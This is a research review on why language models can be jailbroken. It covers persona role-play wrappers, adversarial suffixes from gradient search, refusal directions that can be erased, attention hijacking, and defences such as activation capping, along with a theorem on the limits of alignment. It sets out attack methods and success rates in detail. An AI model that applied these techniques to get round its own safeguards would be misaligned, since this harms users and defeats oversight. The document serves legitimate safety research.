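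*ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in coding sessions too, across 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. This does not necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues' observation that coding conversations stayed stable, because *ContextEcho* followed agents for up to 1,500 steps and measured behavior, not activations. The drift was mainly in the models' tone and how they presented themselves, and a single reminder largely restored the intended manner.

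### Distance and harm

Lu and colleagues next tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harmful answers. They gave each model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, recorded its position on the axis as it answered, and then asked a harmful question. They used ten opening questions per role, for a total of 2,750 openings, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, each in a separate conversation.

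The further the model's activations during its first answer were from the Assistant end, the more often it answered the harmful questions. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. When activations were near the Assistant end, the model very rarely went on to give harmful answers.

Most of the variation remains unexplained because the axis does not capture what kind of character has replaced the Assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant on this axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful behavior possible, and the new character affects how likely it is. This also explains how a safety-monitor persona could strengthen refusal in earlier experiments even though it is also a role.

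### Activation capping

If harmful answers are rare near the Assistant end, preventing a model from moving too far away should reduce them. Constant steering would alter every answer, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues instead used activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Despite its name, capping sets a lower limit on how Assistant-like an activation can be. Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 2. An activation of (5, 3) has a projection of 5. Subtracting τ gives 3, and the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. An activation of (0.5, 3) has a projection of 0.5. Subtracting τ gives −1.5, so the minimum is −1.5, and subtracting −1.5 × (1, 0) from the activation gives (2, 3). The projection rises to 2 and the other number stays the same.

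The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, which they report is close to the average for the default Assistant. They had to apply it at several layers at once (eight of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80). With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In the conversation about machine sentience, capping made Qwen discuss the subject more cautiously and stop encouraging the user's beliefs.

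After a cut of nearly 60% from the original success rates of 65.3% to 88.5%, the models would still give harmful answers to roughly 26% to 35% of the prompts. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same kinds of test that produced this result, so it may be somewhat optimistic. The attacks were static, so the result does not show how capping would perform against someone who rewrote the prompts to defeat it. None of the four ability tests measured fiction or role-play, the legitimate uses that a floor on Assistant-like behavior seems most likely to harm.

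None of the three open models was a frontier model, and each either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off. Lu and colleagues name frontier and reasoning models as the next ones to test. Like other forms of steering, capping is available only to whoever runs the model.

### Does the model still register the harm?

The Assistant Axis measures which character a model is playing, but not what happens to the information that a request is harmful. A role might stop the model from detecting the harm, or it might leave detection intact but weaken its effect on the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues designed their study to distinguish these possibilities.

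They used 920 harmful requests from two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. For instance, the counterpart to a request for an email that tricks staff into revealing their passwords might be a request for an email that reminds staff to change them. They placed both versions in four role-play wrappers, which presented the request as part of an academic analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

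Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and collection. Averaged over the four wrappers, refusal fell to between 0% and 10.4%. The wrapped prompts also left out the system message that told the model to be a helpful assistant in the plain prompts. Gemma, which doesn't support system messages, ran without one in both conditions.

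The researchers compared activations at the request and at the assistant-start tokens, the last tokens the model reads before it begins to answer. At each place, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. This difference, or contrast, removes much of what the two groups share, including their topics and the wrapper.

Let r be the contrast without a wrapper and δ the contrast with one. The score is the projection of δ onto r, relative to the size of r:

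score = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ⟨r, r⟩

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and a score of 0 means nothing remains along that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score "harmfulness retention" at the request and "refusal transfer" at the assistant-start tokens.

Suppose, for example, that each activation has two numbers. At the request, the plain harmful average is (5, 2) and the plain harmless average is (1, 2), so r is (4, 0). With the wrapper, the averages are (6, 5) and (3, 4), so δ is (3, 1). The wrapper has moved both averages but left the difference between them largely intact. Retention is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 12/16, or 0.75.

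Suppose r is (0, 5) and δ is (1, 0.5) at the assistant-start tokens. Refusal transfer is then (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 5) / 25 = 0.10. The score is low both because the contrast has shrunk to about 22% of its original length and because it now points in a noticeably different direction.

The measured values were similar to those in the example. The table gives AdvBench averages over the last quarter of each model's layers. The model refused "reversed" requests only when they were plain, and it refused "kept" requests both plain and in the wrapper.

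| Model | Retention, reversed | Retention, kept | Transfer, reversed | Transfer, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Retention was 0.75 to 0.80 when the wrapper reversed a refusal and about the same when the model kept refusing. Transfer was 0.09 to 0.14 for reversed refusals but 0.26 to 0.30 for those the model kept. The contrast remains strong at the request but becomes weak just before the answer, a pattern Chowdhury and colleagues call safety-relay attenuation. Qwen3 had similar scores for reversed refusals (retention 0.76, transfer 0.07), but it refused nothing inside the wrappers, so there were no kept refusals to compare them with.

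The same pattern appeared on HarmBench and with automatically generated role-play prompts. It also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model that was harder to jailbreak, where one wrapper raised the harmful compliance rate from 2.5% to 34.2%. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made little difference, and it still gave harmful answers to about 90% of the wrapped requests.

High retention is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model still recognises the harm. A request has the same words with or without the wrapper, so some of the contrast at the request would survive even if it reflected only differences in vocabulary. These models also process text from left to right, so instructions placed after a request cannot affect the activations there. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the high scores.

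Comparing transfer between reversed and kept refusals avoids both problems, because the activations come from the same place in the prompt. In some wrappers a model kept only a few refusals, but the difference in transfer remained when the researchers excluded these small groups and used a common reference direction. Gemma's results make the missing system message an unlikely explanation, at least for that model.

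Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing the judgment of harm. Chowdhury and colleagues present their work as extending that finding to the parts of a role-play prompt.

### Restoring the refusal

To test whether the weakened contrast matters, Chowdhury and colleagues restored it by adding the missing difference, r − δ, to the activations at the assistant-start tokens, without changing the prompt. In the best cases, the model then refused every request it had stopped refusing because of the wrapper. Removing the contrast from plain harmful requests made the model refuse less often, and in the most extreme case it failed to refuse 96.8% of them. The activations at these few tokens can therefore determine whether a model refuses.

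These maximum effects came from a search over many settings, and the same requests served both to construct the directions and to test them. The effects also varied considerably. In Qwen3, restoring the contrast raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points in the security exercise but only 0.2 in the military briefing.

A related experiment showed why such an edit would make a poor safeguard. The researchers shifted the activations of wrapped prompts towards the average for prompts without the scenario. Compliance with harmful requests fell by 13 to 72 points across all four models, but refusal of the harmless counterparts rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit made these two models more likely to refuse in general, without restoring their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

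### The persona's share

Chowdhury and colleagues divided their role-play wrapper into the persona, which specifies who should answer and what the assignment is; the scenario, which frames the request; and the instructions after the request, which set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations of these three parts, from the bare request to the complete wrapper, and kept the policy on system messages the same throughout.

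Averaged over the four models, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4. The full results for the three smaller models show how strongly the parts depend on one another:

| Parts of the wrapper | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
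| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona alone raised harmful compliance by less than four points. It raised compliance by 31 points when added to the scenario and by about 25 when added to the instructions. When both were already present, it added less than it did to either one, perhaps because compliance was already high. Since the persona's effect depends on which other parts are present, one reasonable summary is its average contribution over the six orders in which the three parts could be added. By that calculation, the persona accounts for about 15 points of the 66-point difference between the bare request and the complete wrapper, the scenario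 for 24 and the instructions for 27.

The persona's contribution is also the least certain. The judge marked about 16% of the answers in this experiment as uncertain. If every uncertain or unclassified answer were relabelled in the least favourable way, the effects of the scenario and the instructions would still be positive, at 9.9 and 17.9 points. The persona's effect could fall to −26.5 or rise to 46.3 points, depending on how those answers were relabelled. Errors that extreme are unlikely, but the persona's estimated effect of 12.4 points depends more on the judge's labels than the other two estimates do.

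As with the angel and the demon, the effect of a persona depends on which character the model plays. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a persona alone had a small effect, but they cast the model as an analyst, an officer or another respectable professional, who could plausibly decline a harmful request. The persona jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues tested succeeded at least 65% of the time. Those personas came from Shah and colleagues' dataset, which included extremists who already favoured the harm in question. The studies also used different models, requests and judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

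### The search for a circuit

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to find the computations responsible for overriding the refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, using the security-exercise wrapper without its persona. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activations separately. The researchers ran the same request with and without one part of the wrapper, then copied the output of selected heads or of an MLP from the run without that part into the run with it.

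Replacing the outputs of three attention heads in a single layer with their outputs from the run without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points. For the instructions, the most influential component was an MLP in an earlier layer, and replacing its output in the same way lowered compliance by 33.3 points. The reverse transfers had weaker effects. Copying the three heads' outputs from a prompt with the scenario into one without it raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads do not work like a simple switch. The researchers confirmed the effects on 258 requests they had set aside, but 230 had appeared in their earlier analyses, so the test was not fully independent.

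The researchers also tried to establish what the three heads do. One hypothesis was that the heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Transfers between the two kinds of instruction changed the answers substantially, but so did some transfers between different wordings of the instruction to analyse.

Another experiment tested whether the MLP linked to the instructions works through a group of attention heads two layers later. If so, restoring those heads' original outputs should have weakened the effect of changing the MLP, but it made no difference. The components clearly influence whether this one small model complies, but the experiments did not identify a complete circuit from the wrapper to the answer.

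## How can a string that reads as nonsense undo a refusal?

An adversarial suffix is an adversarial string placed after a request. Even when the suffix looks like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, it can make a model answer a request that the model otherwise refuses. Much of the research into these strings builds on a search method that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The method requires only a number that shows how close the model is to agreeing, not a theory of why it refuses.

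### Aiming for an agreeing start

For that number, Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to help and restating the request. They didn't use the probability of one particular harmful text, because a request has many possible answers and a string that produced one fixed text would be useless for any other request.

Restating the request in the target helps the search find a string that makes the model agree to that request. If the target were simply "yes", the search could succeed with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke, because the model would say "yes" to the joke.

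If x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and a is the agreeing start, the search tries to reduce the loss

L(x) = −log P(a | x)

The loss is large when the agreeing start is improbable and approaches zero as that start becomes certain. Suppose a model gives the agreeing start a probability of 0.001. The loss is then about 6.9, using natural logarithms, and the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are about −6.9. If a suffix raises the log-odds by 9, to about 2.1, the probability rises to 1 / (1 + e^−2.1), or about 0.89, and the loss falls to about 0.12.

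Suppose the shift of 9 comes from nine changes to the string, each adding 1 to the log-odds. The probability is about 2% after three changes, 13% after five and 52% after seven. Someone who read only the model's answers would see almost only refusals at first, so they could not tell a helpful change from a useless one. The loss falls with each of these changes, so the search can make progress long before the answers look any different.

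The method relies on the model continuing its answer the way it began. Wei and colleagues relied on the same tendency when they gave GPT-4 a plain instruction to start with an enthusiastic yes.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines a more direct case, called prefilling, in which someone writes an agreeing start to the model's answer and lets the model continue. Blocking some of the early attention from the answer back to that opening raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% for a matched control. The opening therefore continues to have some influence on the answer, but this route explains only part of the effect, since about three-quarters of the answers still contained no refusal.

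### Searching through tokens

Researchers had long known how to fool image classifiers by calculating which way to adjust each pixel and then changing it very slightly. The text of a prompt can't be changed by such small amounts, because each position holds one token or another, with nothing in between.

The number of possible strings is also enormous. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², sequences of 20 tokens. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defences, likewise puts the number for that length above 10¹⁰⁰. A search that replaced one token at a time would still have 20 × 128,000, or about 2.6 million, replacements to test at every step, and would have to run the model for each test.

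Gradients make the search manageable. Everything a model calculates is smooth except the choice of tokens, so a program can work out how the loss would change if it blended a little of a different token into a position. One such calculation estimates the effect of every possible replacement. The estimates are rough because a real replacement swaps the whole token, so the program runs the model on some of the promising candidates to find out which ones lower the loss.

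None of these ideas was new in 2023. Earlier methods had used gradients to choose tokens, but Carlini and colleagues found that automatic searches could not reliably overcome the refusals of aligned models. Zou and colleagues attribute their success to how they combined existing techniques.

The search requires gradients, which only someone with the model's parameters can compute. To attack a closed model this way, an attacker must find a string on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one. Strings also vary in universality, which is how many different requests a single string works for.

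### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues searched for a separate string for each of 100 harmful requests. The strings made Vicuna 7B, an open model, attempt to comply with 99 of the requests. An attempt counted as a success even if the instructions would not have worked. Vicuna was an easy target, since an older search method called AutoPrompt succeeded on 95 of the 100. Llama 2 7B Chat resisted more often. Their search method succeeded on 56 requests against it, and AutoPrompt succeeded on 45.

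The researchers then searched for a single string that worked on 25 requests at once and tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. On Llama 2, the shared string did better than strings made for individual requests. This may be because a search across many requests is less likely to settle on a string that depends on the wording of one, though the two tests also used different requests.

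To test transfer, Zou and colleagues searched for strings on versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added the strings to 388 new requests and gave them to closed models. The table compares results for the requests alone, with a plain instruction to begin by agreeing, with the best of the short strings, and with four strings tried on each request, where success with any one counts.

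| Model | Request alone | Plain instruction | Best short string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These results are dated, since current models respond differently to such strings. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in the detailed results only GPT-3.5 comes near that figure. GPT-3.5's rate also depends heavily on how successes are counted. It was 47.4% with the best short string and 86.6% when at least one of four strings had to work. PaLM 2 was at a further disadvantage because the researchers sampled eight answers each time and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied. The much lower rate for Claude applies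 only to Claude 2, at 2.1%, or about eight of the 388 requests.

The strings may have worked so often on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Research on images had shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and one trained to imitate it. Zou and colleagues therefore warn that the lower rates for other models are poor evidence that those models were more robust. But imitation cannot easily explain the successes on PaLM 2. The strings may also transfer because models trained on similar text learn some of the same patterns, including patterns that mean nothing to people but help predict the next token. Zou and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

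Some strings were partly readable. One contained a garbled instruction that resembled the search's objective, although nobody had put it there. Zou and colleagues had the impression that searches over more requests and models produced such fragments more often. A string that reads as nonsense may therefore contain some ordinary instructions. But the readable parts probably don't fully explain the effect, because the plain instruction to agree was far less effective than the strings on every model except Claude 2, where neither worked well.

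### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal difference between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations at the template tokens after the request, separately for harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages. Doing this at different layers and tokens gave them a set of candidate directions, and they chose the one that controlled refusal most effectively with the least effect on other behavior.

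The researchers tested the chosen direction by erasing it from the model's activations. If the direction is (1, 0) and an activation is (3, 4), erasing the direction leaves (0, 4). Erasing it throughout the model sharply lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests, and the models produced harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

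The models kept most of their abilities without the direction. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores in general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some TruthfulQA questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

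Calling refusal a "single direction" is nevertheless too strong. After researchers erased the direction from Llama 2 70B, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench requests with no system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default one. Something in the model could therefore still support refusal without the direction.

Later work also found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety and content policy refusals were closer to one another than to those for requests that the model lacked the ability or information to fulfil. But steering along any of them had similar effects, which the paper attributes to a shared core of internal features. *Minionese* (2026) cites research by Wollschläger and colleagues that describes families of directions that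 can control refusal.

### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues used their refusal direction to examine an adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests through the model with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the activations pointed strongly in the refusal direction both with no suffix and with a random one. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. Adding odd text after a request is therefore not enough to produce this effect.

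The researchers then found the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew information mainly from the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was present, they drew more from it and less from the request, and they contributed less to the refusal direction.

A suffix cannot change the activations of the request tokens before it, so the template tokens at the end of the prompt are a natural place to look for its effect. Other evidence suggests that these template tokens matter for refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left them out in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B.

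Arditi and colleagues examined only one suffix in one small model and did not claim to have a full explanation. Other strings may work differently.

### The route from the suffix to the answer

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested the explanation on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used Zou and colleagues' method to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and tried them on 741 harmful requests, for nearly 900,000 combinations. The suffixes were not independent, because they came from 300 searches and included some from intermediate stages.

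Each search used a single request, but most of the resulting strings succeeded on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest ones succeeded on 20% to 60%. The strings also made attacks more successful when the answer was prefilled with an agreeing start, which suggests that they do more than produce such a start.

To find how a suffix affects the answer, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention to the suffix from one later part of the sequence at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked it from the assistant-start tokens. The answer's tokens could still attend to the suffix directly, but this was seldom enough for the attack to succeed. Blocking attention from other parts of the sequence only occasionally made an attack fail.

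The assistant-start tokens carry information from the suffix that affects more than the first words of the answer. The researchers tested this by blocking the same route and forcing the answer to start with an agreeing word, and the attacks still failed almost every time. Even when they supplied a whole agreeing opening, which makes refusal much less likely, blocking the route made the attack fail more than 60% of the time for most suffixes.

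A second experiment tested whether activity at these tokens was enough to make an attack succeed. The researchers used 300 pairs of prompts, each with one failed and one successful attack making the same request. They copied the attention output at the assistant-start tokens from the successful run into the failed one, a technique called patching. The text of the failed prompt stayed the same, but in most cases the model now gave a harmful answer. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate slightly.

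Patching shows that a change at these few tokens can be enough to undo a refusal, but it doesn't isolate the suffix's effect, because the researchers copied the whole attention output at those tokens, which combines information from everything earlier in the prompt. The blocking experiment is more direct evidence that the suffix is responsible.

In the role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests also weakened at the assistant-start tokens. A readable story and an unreadable string can thus interfere with refusal at the same point in the prompt, though not necessarily in the same way.

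### Measuring dominance

The model's attention output at a token is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens and from the token itself. Ben-Tov and colleagues used this to calculate how much of the output at the last token before the answer came from each part of the prompt. If y is the total attention output in a layer and s is the part of it that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance score is

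dominance = ⟨s, y⟩ / ⟨y, y⟩

The scores of all the parts add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, −1), the request (1, 2) and the template (0, −1). The total is (4, 0). The suffix's score is then (3 × 4 + (−1) × 0) / 16 = 0.75, the request's is 0.25, and the template's is 0 because its contribution is at right angles to the total.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared adversarial suffixes with five other kinds of text after the same 30 harmful requests: random characters or words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, forceful but harmless instructions about how to begin, and hand-written instructions to agree. Across the upper half of the layers, the adversarial suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the attention output as the other texts, while the request contributed far less than usual. In some layers, the suffix accounted for nearly all of the output. The researchers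 call this effect hijacking.

Hand-written instructions are also jailbreak attempts, but their dominance is lower. This suggests that hijacking is characteristic of this type of searched string and that not every jailbreak requires it.

### Why some strings work on many requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues next asked whether dominance could explain why some strings worked on many more requests than others. They calculated the average dominance of 350 suffixes across a set of harmful requests, without generating any answers, and compared it with each suffix's success rate across the full collection. In layer 20 of Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that dominance and success rate put the suffixes in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.)

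They chose layer 20 because its correlation was among the highest, which could have exaggerated the result. But they chose it using ten requests and found a similar value with 20 others. Repeating the test with 100 suffixes for Qwen2.5 1.5B gave a correlation of 0.62 in layer 21.

The researchers repeated the comparison using only combinations of string and request that the model had refused, because successful attacks might have high dominance simply because they succeed. The strings that were generally more successful still had higher dominance, so dominance seems to be a property of the string itself.

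A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the difference between strings unexplained. The most universal strings all had unusually high dominance, but dominance measures only how much the suffix contributes, not what it contributes. Two strings with equal scores could push the model in different directions.

### Weakening the effect

If hijacking helps cause these jailbreaks, weakening it should make them fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this without marking which part of a prompt was the suffix. For every prompt, harmful or not, they selected the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's message to the assistant-start tokens and reduced each to a tenth of its strength.

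For each of three models, they tested 1,500 attack prompts chosen so that about 60% succeeded before the change. They also measured performance on two ordinary tests, MMLU and AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MMLU | Change in AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |
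| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points | −0.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |

The change more than halved attack success in every model and slightly reduced ordinary performance. Together with the blocking experiment, this is good evidence that the unusually strong connections help cause the jailbreaks. The 60% starting rate resulted from the researchers' choice of prompts, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable the models were in general.

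The strings came from searches against unmodified models, and a new search against a model with weakened connections might find strings that work in another way. Even without a new search, many attacks still worked after the change, with a success rate of 23.7% in Llama.

Ben-Tov and colleagues did most of their detailed analysis on Gemma 2 2B and repeated the main results on one or both of the other two models. All three are small, open transformers, and all the adversarial suffixes came from one search method. The researchers leave open whether hijacking occurs with other designs or other kinds of attack, and they did not examine the role of the MLPs.

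### What remains of the harm signal

A model that attends strongly to the suffix can retain the information that a request is harmful, because other parts of the model may still use the activations at the request. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes almost eliminated their refusal signal, and noted that an earlier paper on representation engineering had found a harmfulness signal that such suffixes barely changed. These seemingly contradictory results are compatible if the two signals are separate, as Zhao and colleagues later argued.

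Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, offer an explanation based on attention heads. Attacks suppressed certain heads, mostly in early layers, an effect they attribute specifically to the tokens of the attack. Other heads, in the middle layers, continued to respond to harmful content even when the attack succeeded, and their signals were clear enough for a detector to use without further training. In such cases, the model fails to refuse even though it still has information that could have supported a refusal.

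This helps explain how a meaningless string can have such a specific effect. The string only has to reduce how much the model's information about a request influences the few tokens that strongly affect how the answer begins. It doesn't have to erase that information or make the model classify the request as harmless.

### Reading a suffix with concept vectors

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, examined the direction in which suffixes push a model. That October they published 1,036 concept vectors, each an activation direction for a pair of opposites such as honesty and deception. To derive each vector, they had language models write 1,000 stories illustrating one side and 1,000 matched stories illustrating the other.

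The researchers then searched for suffixes for 620 harmful requests on each of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured the angle between each concept vector and the average activation at the last token before the answer, with and without the suffix. On the 520 requests from AdvBench, the suffixes raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 56.9% for Qwen, from 6.5% to 38.1% for Llama and from 0.6% to 9.8% for Gemma.

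In all three models, many of the largest shifts were towards the unsafe side of safety concepts. Several concerned familiar jailbreaking methods. The activations moved from resisting requests framed as hypothetical towards complying with them, and from refusing to reveal secrets during role-play towards revealing them. In Qwen, they also moved from policy-based refusal towards persona-based compliance, although the prompts contained an unreadable string and no persona. The shifts were present before the model began its answer.

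Not every label can be taken literally. In Llama, the ten largest shifts on AdvBench included inclusive to exclusive design and guilt to innocence, which have little to do with most of the requests. The vectors also overlap considerably. In Qwen, six underlying directions capture 64% of the total squared length of all 1,036 vectors, so one broad change could shift many concepts at once. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading may come from a related direction. They also compared the suffixes with no suffix, not with random text, so part of each shift could be a response to any strange string.

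Steering provided a stronger test. The researchers chose the five concepts that had shifted most at a fixed layer and pushed the activations at the last token back towards the safe side, one concept at a time. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and compared the results with those from equally large pushes in random directions. The table shows the average scores on AdvBench at the strongest setting.

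| Model | Suffix alone | Push towards safe concepts | Push in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen and Llama, steering with the safe concepts reduced harm much more than steering in random directions, so at least some of the measured shifts affect behavior. Random steering also lowered Qwen's harm score considerably, which suggests that these attacks are fairly easy to disrupt in that model. The effect in Gemma was very small, but the suffixes had rarely worked on Gemma anyway. On 100 ordinary, harmless requests, the same steering caused no safety refusals in Llama or Gemma and at most 0.6% in Qwen. The requests did not include harmless questions that sound dangerous, where a push towards refusal would be more likely to cause mistakes.

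## Can alignment training rule out every such prompt?

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests under the personas and strings they already know about. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that training cannot protect a model against every possible prompt if the model behaves like a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved speakers and training only makes the ill-behaved ones rarer. How far the proof applies to real models depends mainly on whether they meet these conditions.

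### Scores and mixtures

The framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, considers one behavior at a time, such as politeness. A function B gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The model's expected score after a prompt s is the average score of the next sentence x, weighted by probability:

expected score after s = Σ P(x | s) × B(x), summed over all sentences x

If a model's next sentence scores +1 with 90% probability and −1 otherwise, its expected score is 0.8. Alignment training is meant to raise this score. The definition assumes that every sentence has a true score, which is doubtful for behaviors that people judge differently. It also covers only the next sentence, so a polite opening followed by harmful instructions would score well.

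A model learns from many sources, some courteous and some abusive. Wolf and colleagues therefore write the probability of a text as a weighted sum over sources, which they sort into two groups:

P(s) = α × P₋(s) + (1 − α) × P₊(s)

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read any prompt. A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

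log-odds of P₋ after s = log(α / (1 − α)) + log(P₋(s) / P₊(s))

The first term is the starting log-odds. The second is the log-evidence, which is large when P₋ is much more likely than P₊ to produce the text in the prompt.

### The theorem

The theorem has three conditions. The weight α must be greater than zero. The expected score of P₋ must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Finally, P₋ must be distinguishable from P₊: when one samples a text from P₋, each new sentence must add more than β units of log-evidence on average, however long the text already is. (This average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Melamed and colleagues used to compare prompts.)

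If these conditions hold, then for any margin ε, however small, some prompt brings the expected score of the whole model below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

To prove this, Wolf and colleagues build the prompt from text drawn from P₋. Averaged over all such texts of n sentences, the log-evidence is more than βn, so at least one text must provide that much. With enough sentences, the weight of P₋ comes close to 1 and the model responds almost exactly as P₋ would.

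Lowering α, the starting weight of the ill-behaved component, helps little. Suppose, for simplicity, that each sentence of the prompt adds exactly one unit of log-evidence for that component. If α is one in a million, the starting log-odds are about −13.8, so 14 sentences bring the odds to roughly even. If α is one in a billion, the log-odds are about −20.7, and it takes 21 sentences. The table shows the component's weight as the prompt grows.

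| Sentences in the prompt | Starting weight of one in a million | Starting weight of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 7 | 0.11% | 0.0001% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.12% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 28 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Training that made the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer would add only seven sentences to the prompt needed. The theorem guarantees more than even odds, so it requires slightly longer prompts. With ε at 0.1, 18 sentences are enough if the component's share is one in a million, and 25 if it is one in a billion.

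### The persona reading

This is the same calculation as the sum over characters in the role-play account, with the characters sorted into two groups. Wolf and colleagues see jailbreaks that cast the model as a malicious persona as a large-scale demonstration of their result. On this reading, alignment training makes the malicious character unlikely but still possible, and the prompt is evidence that this character is speaking.

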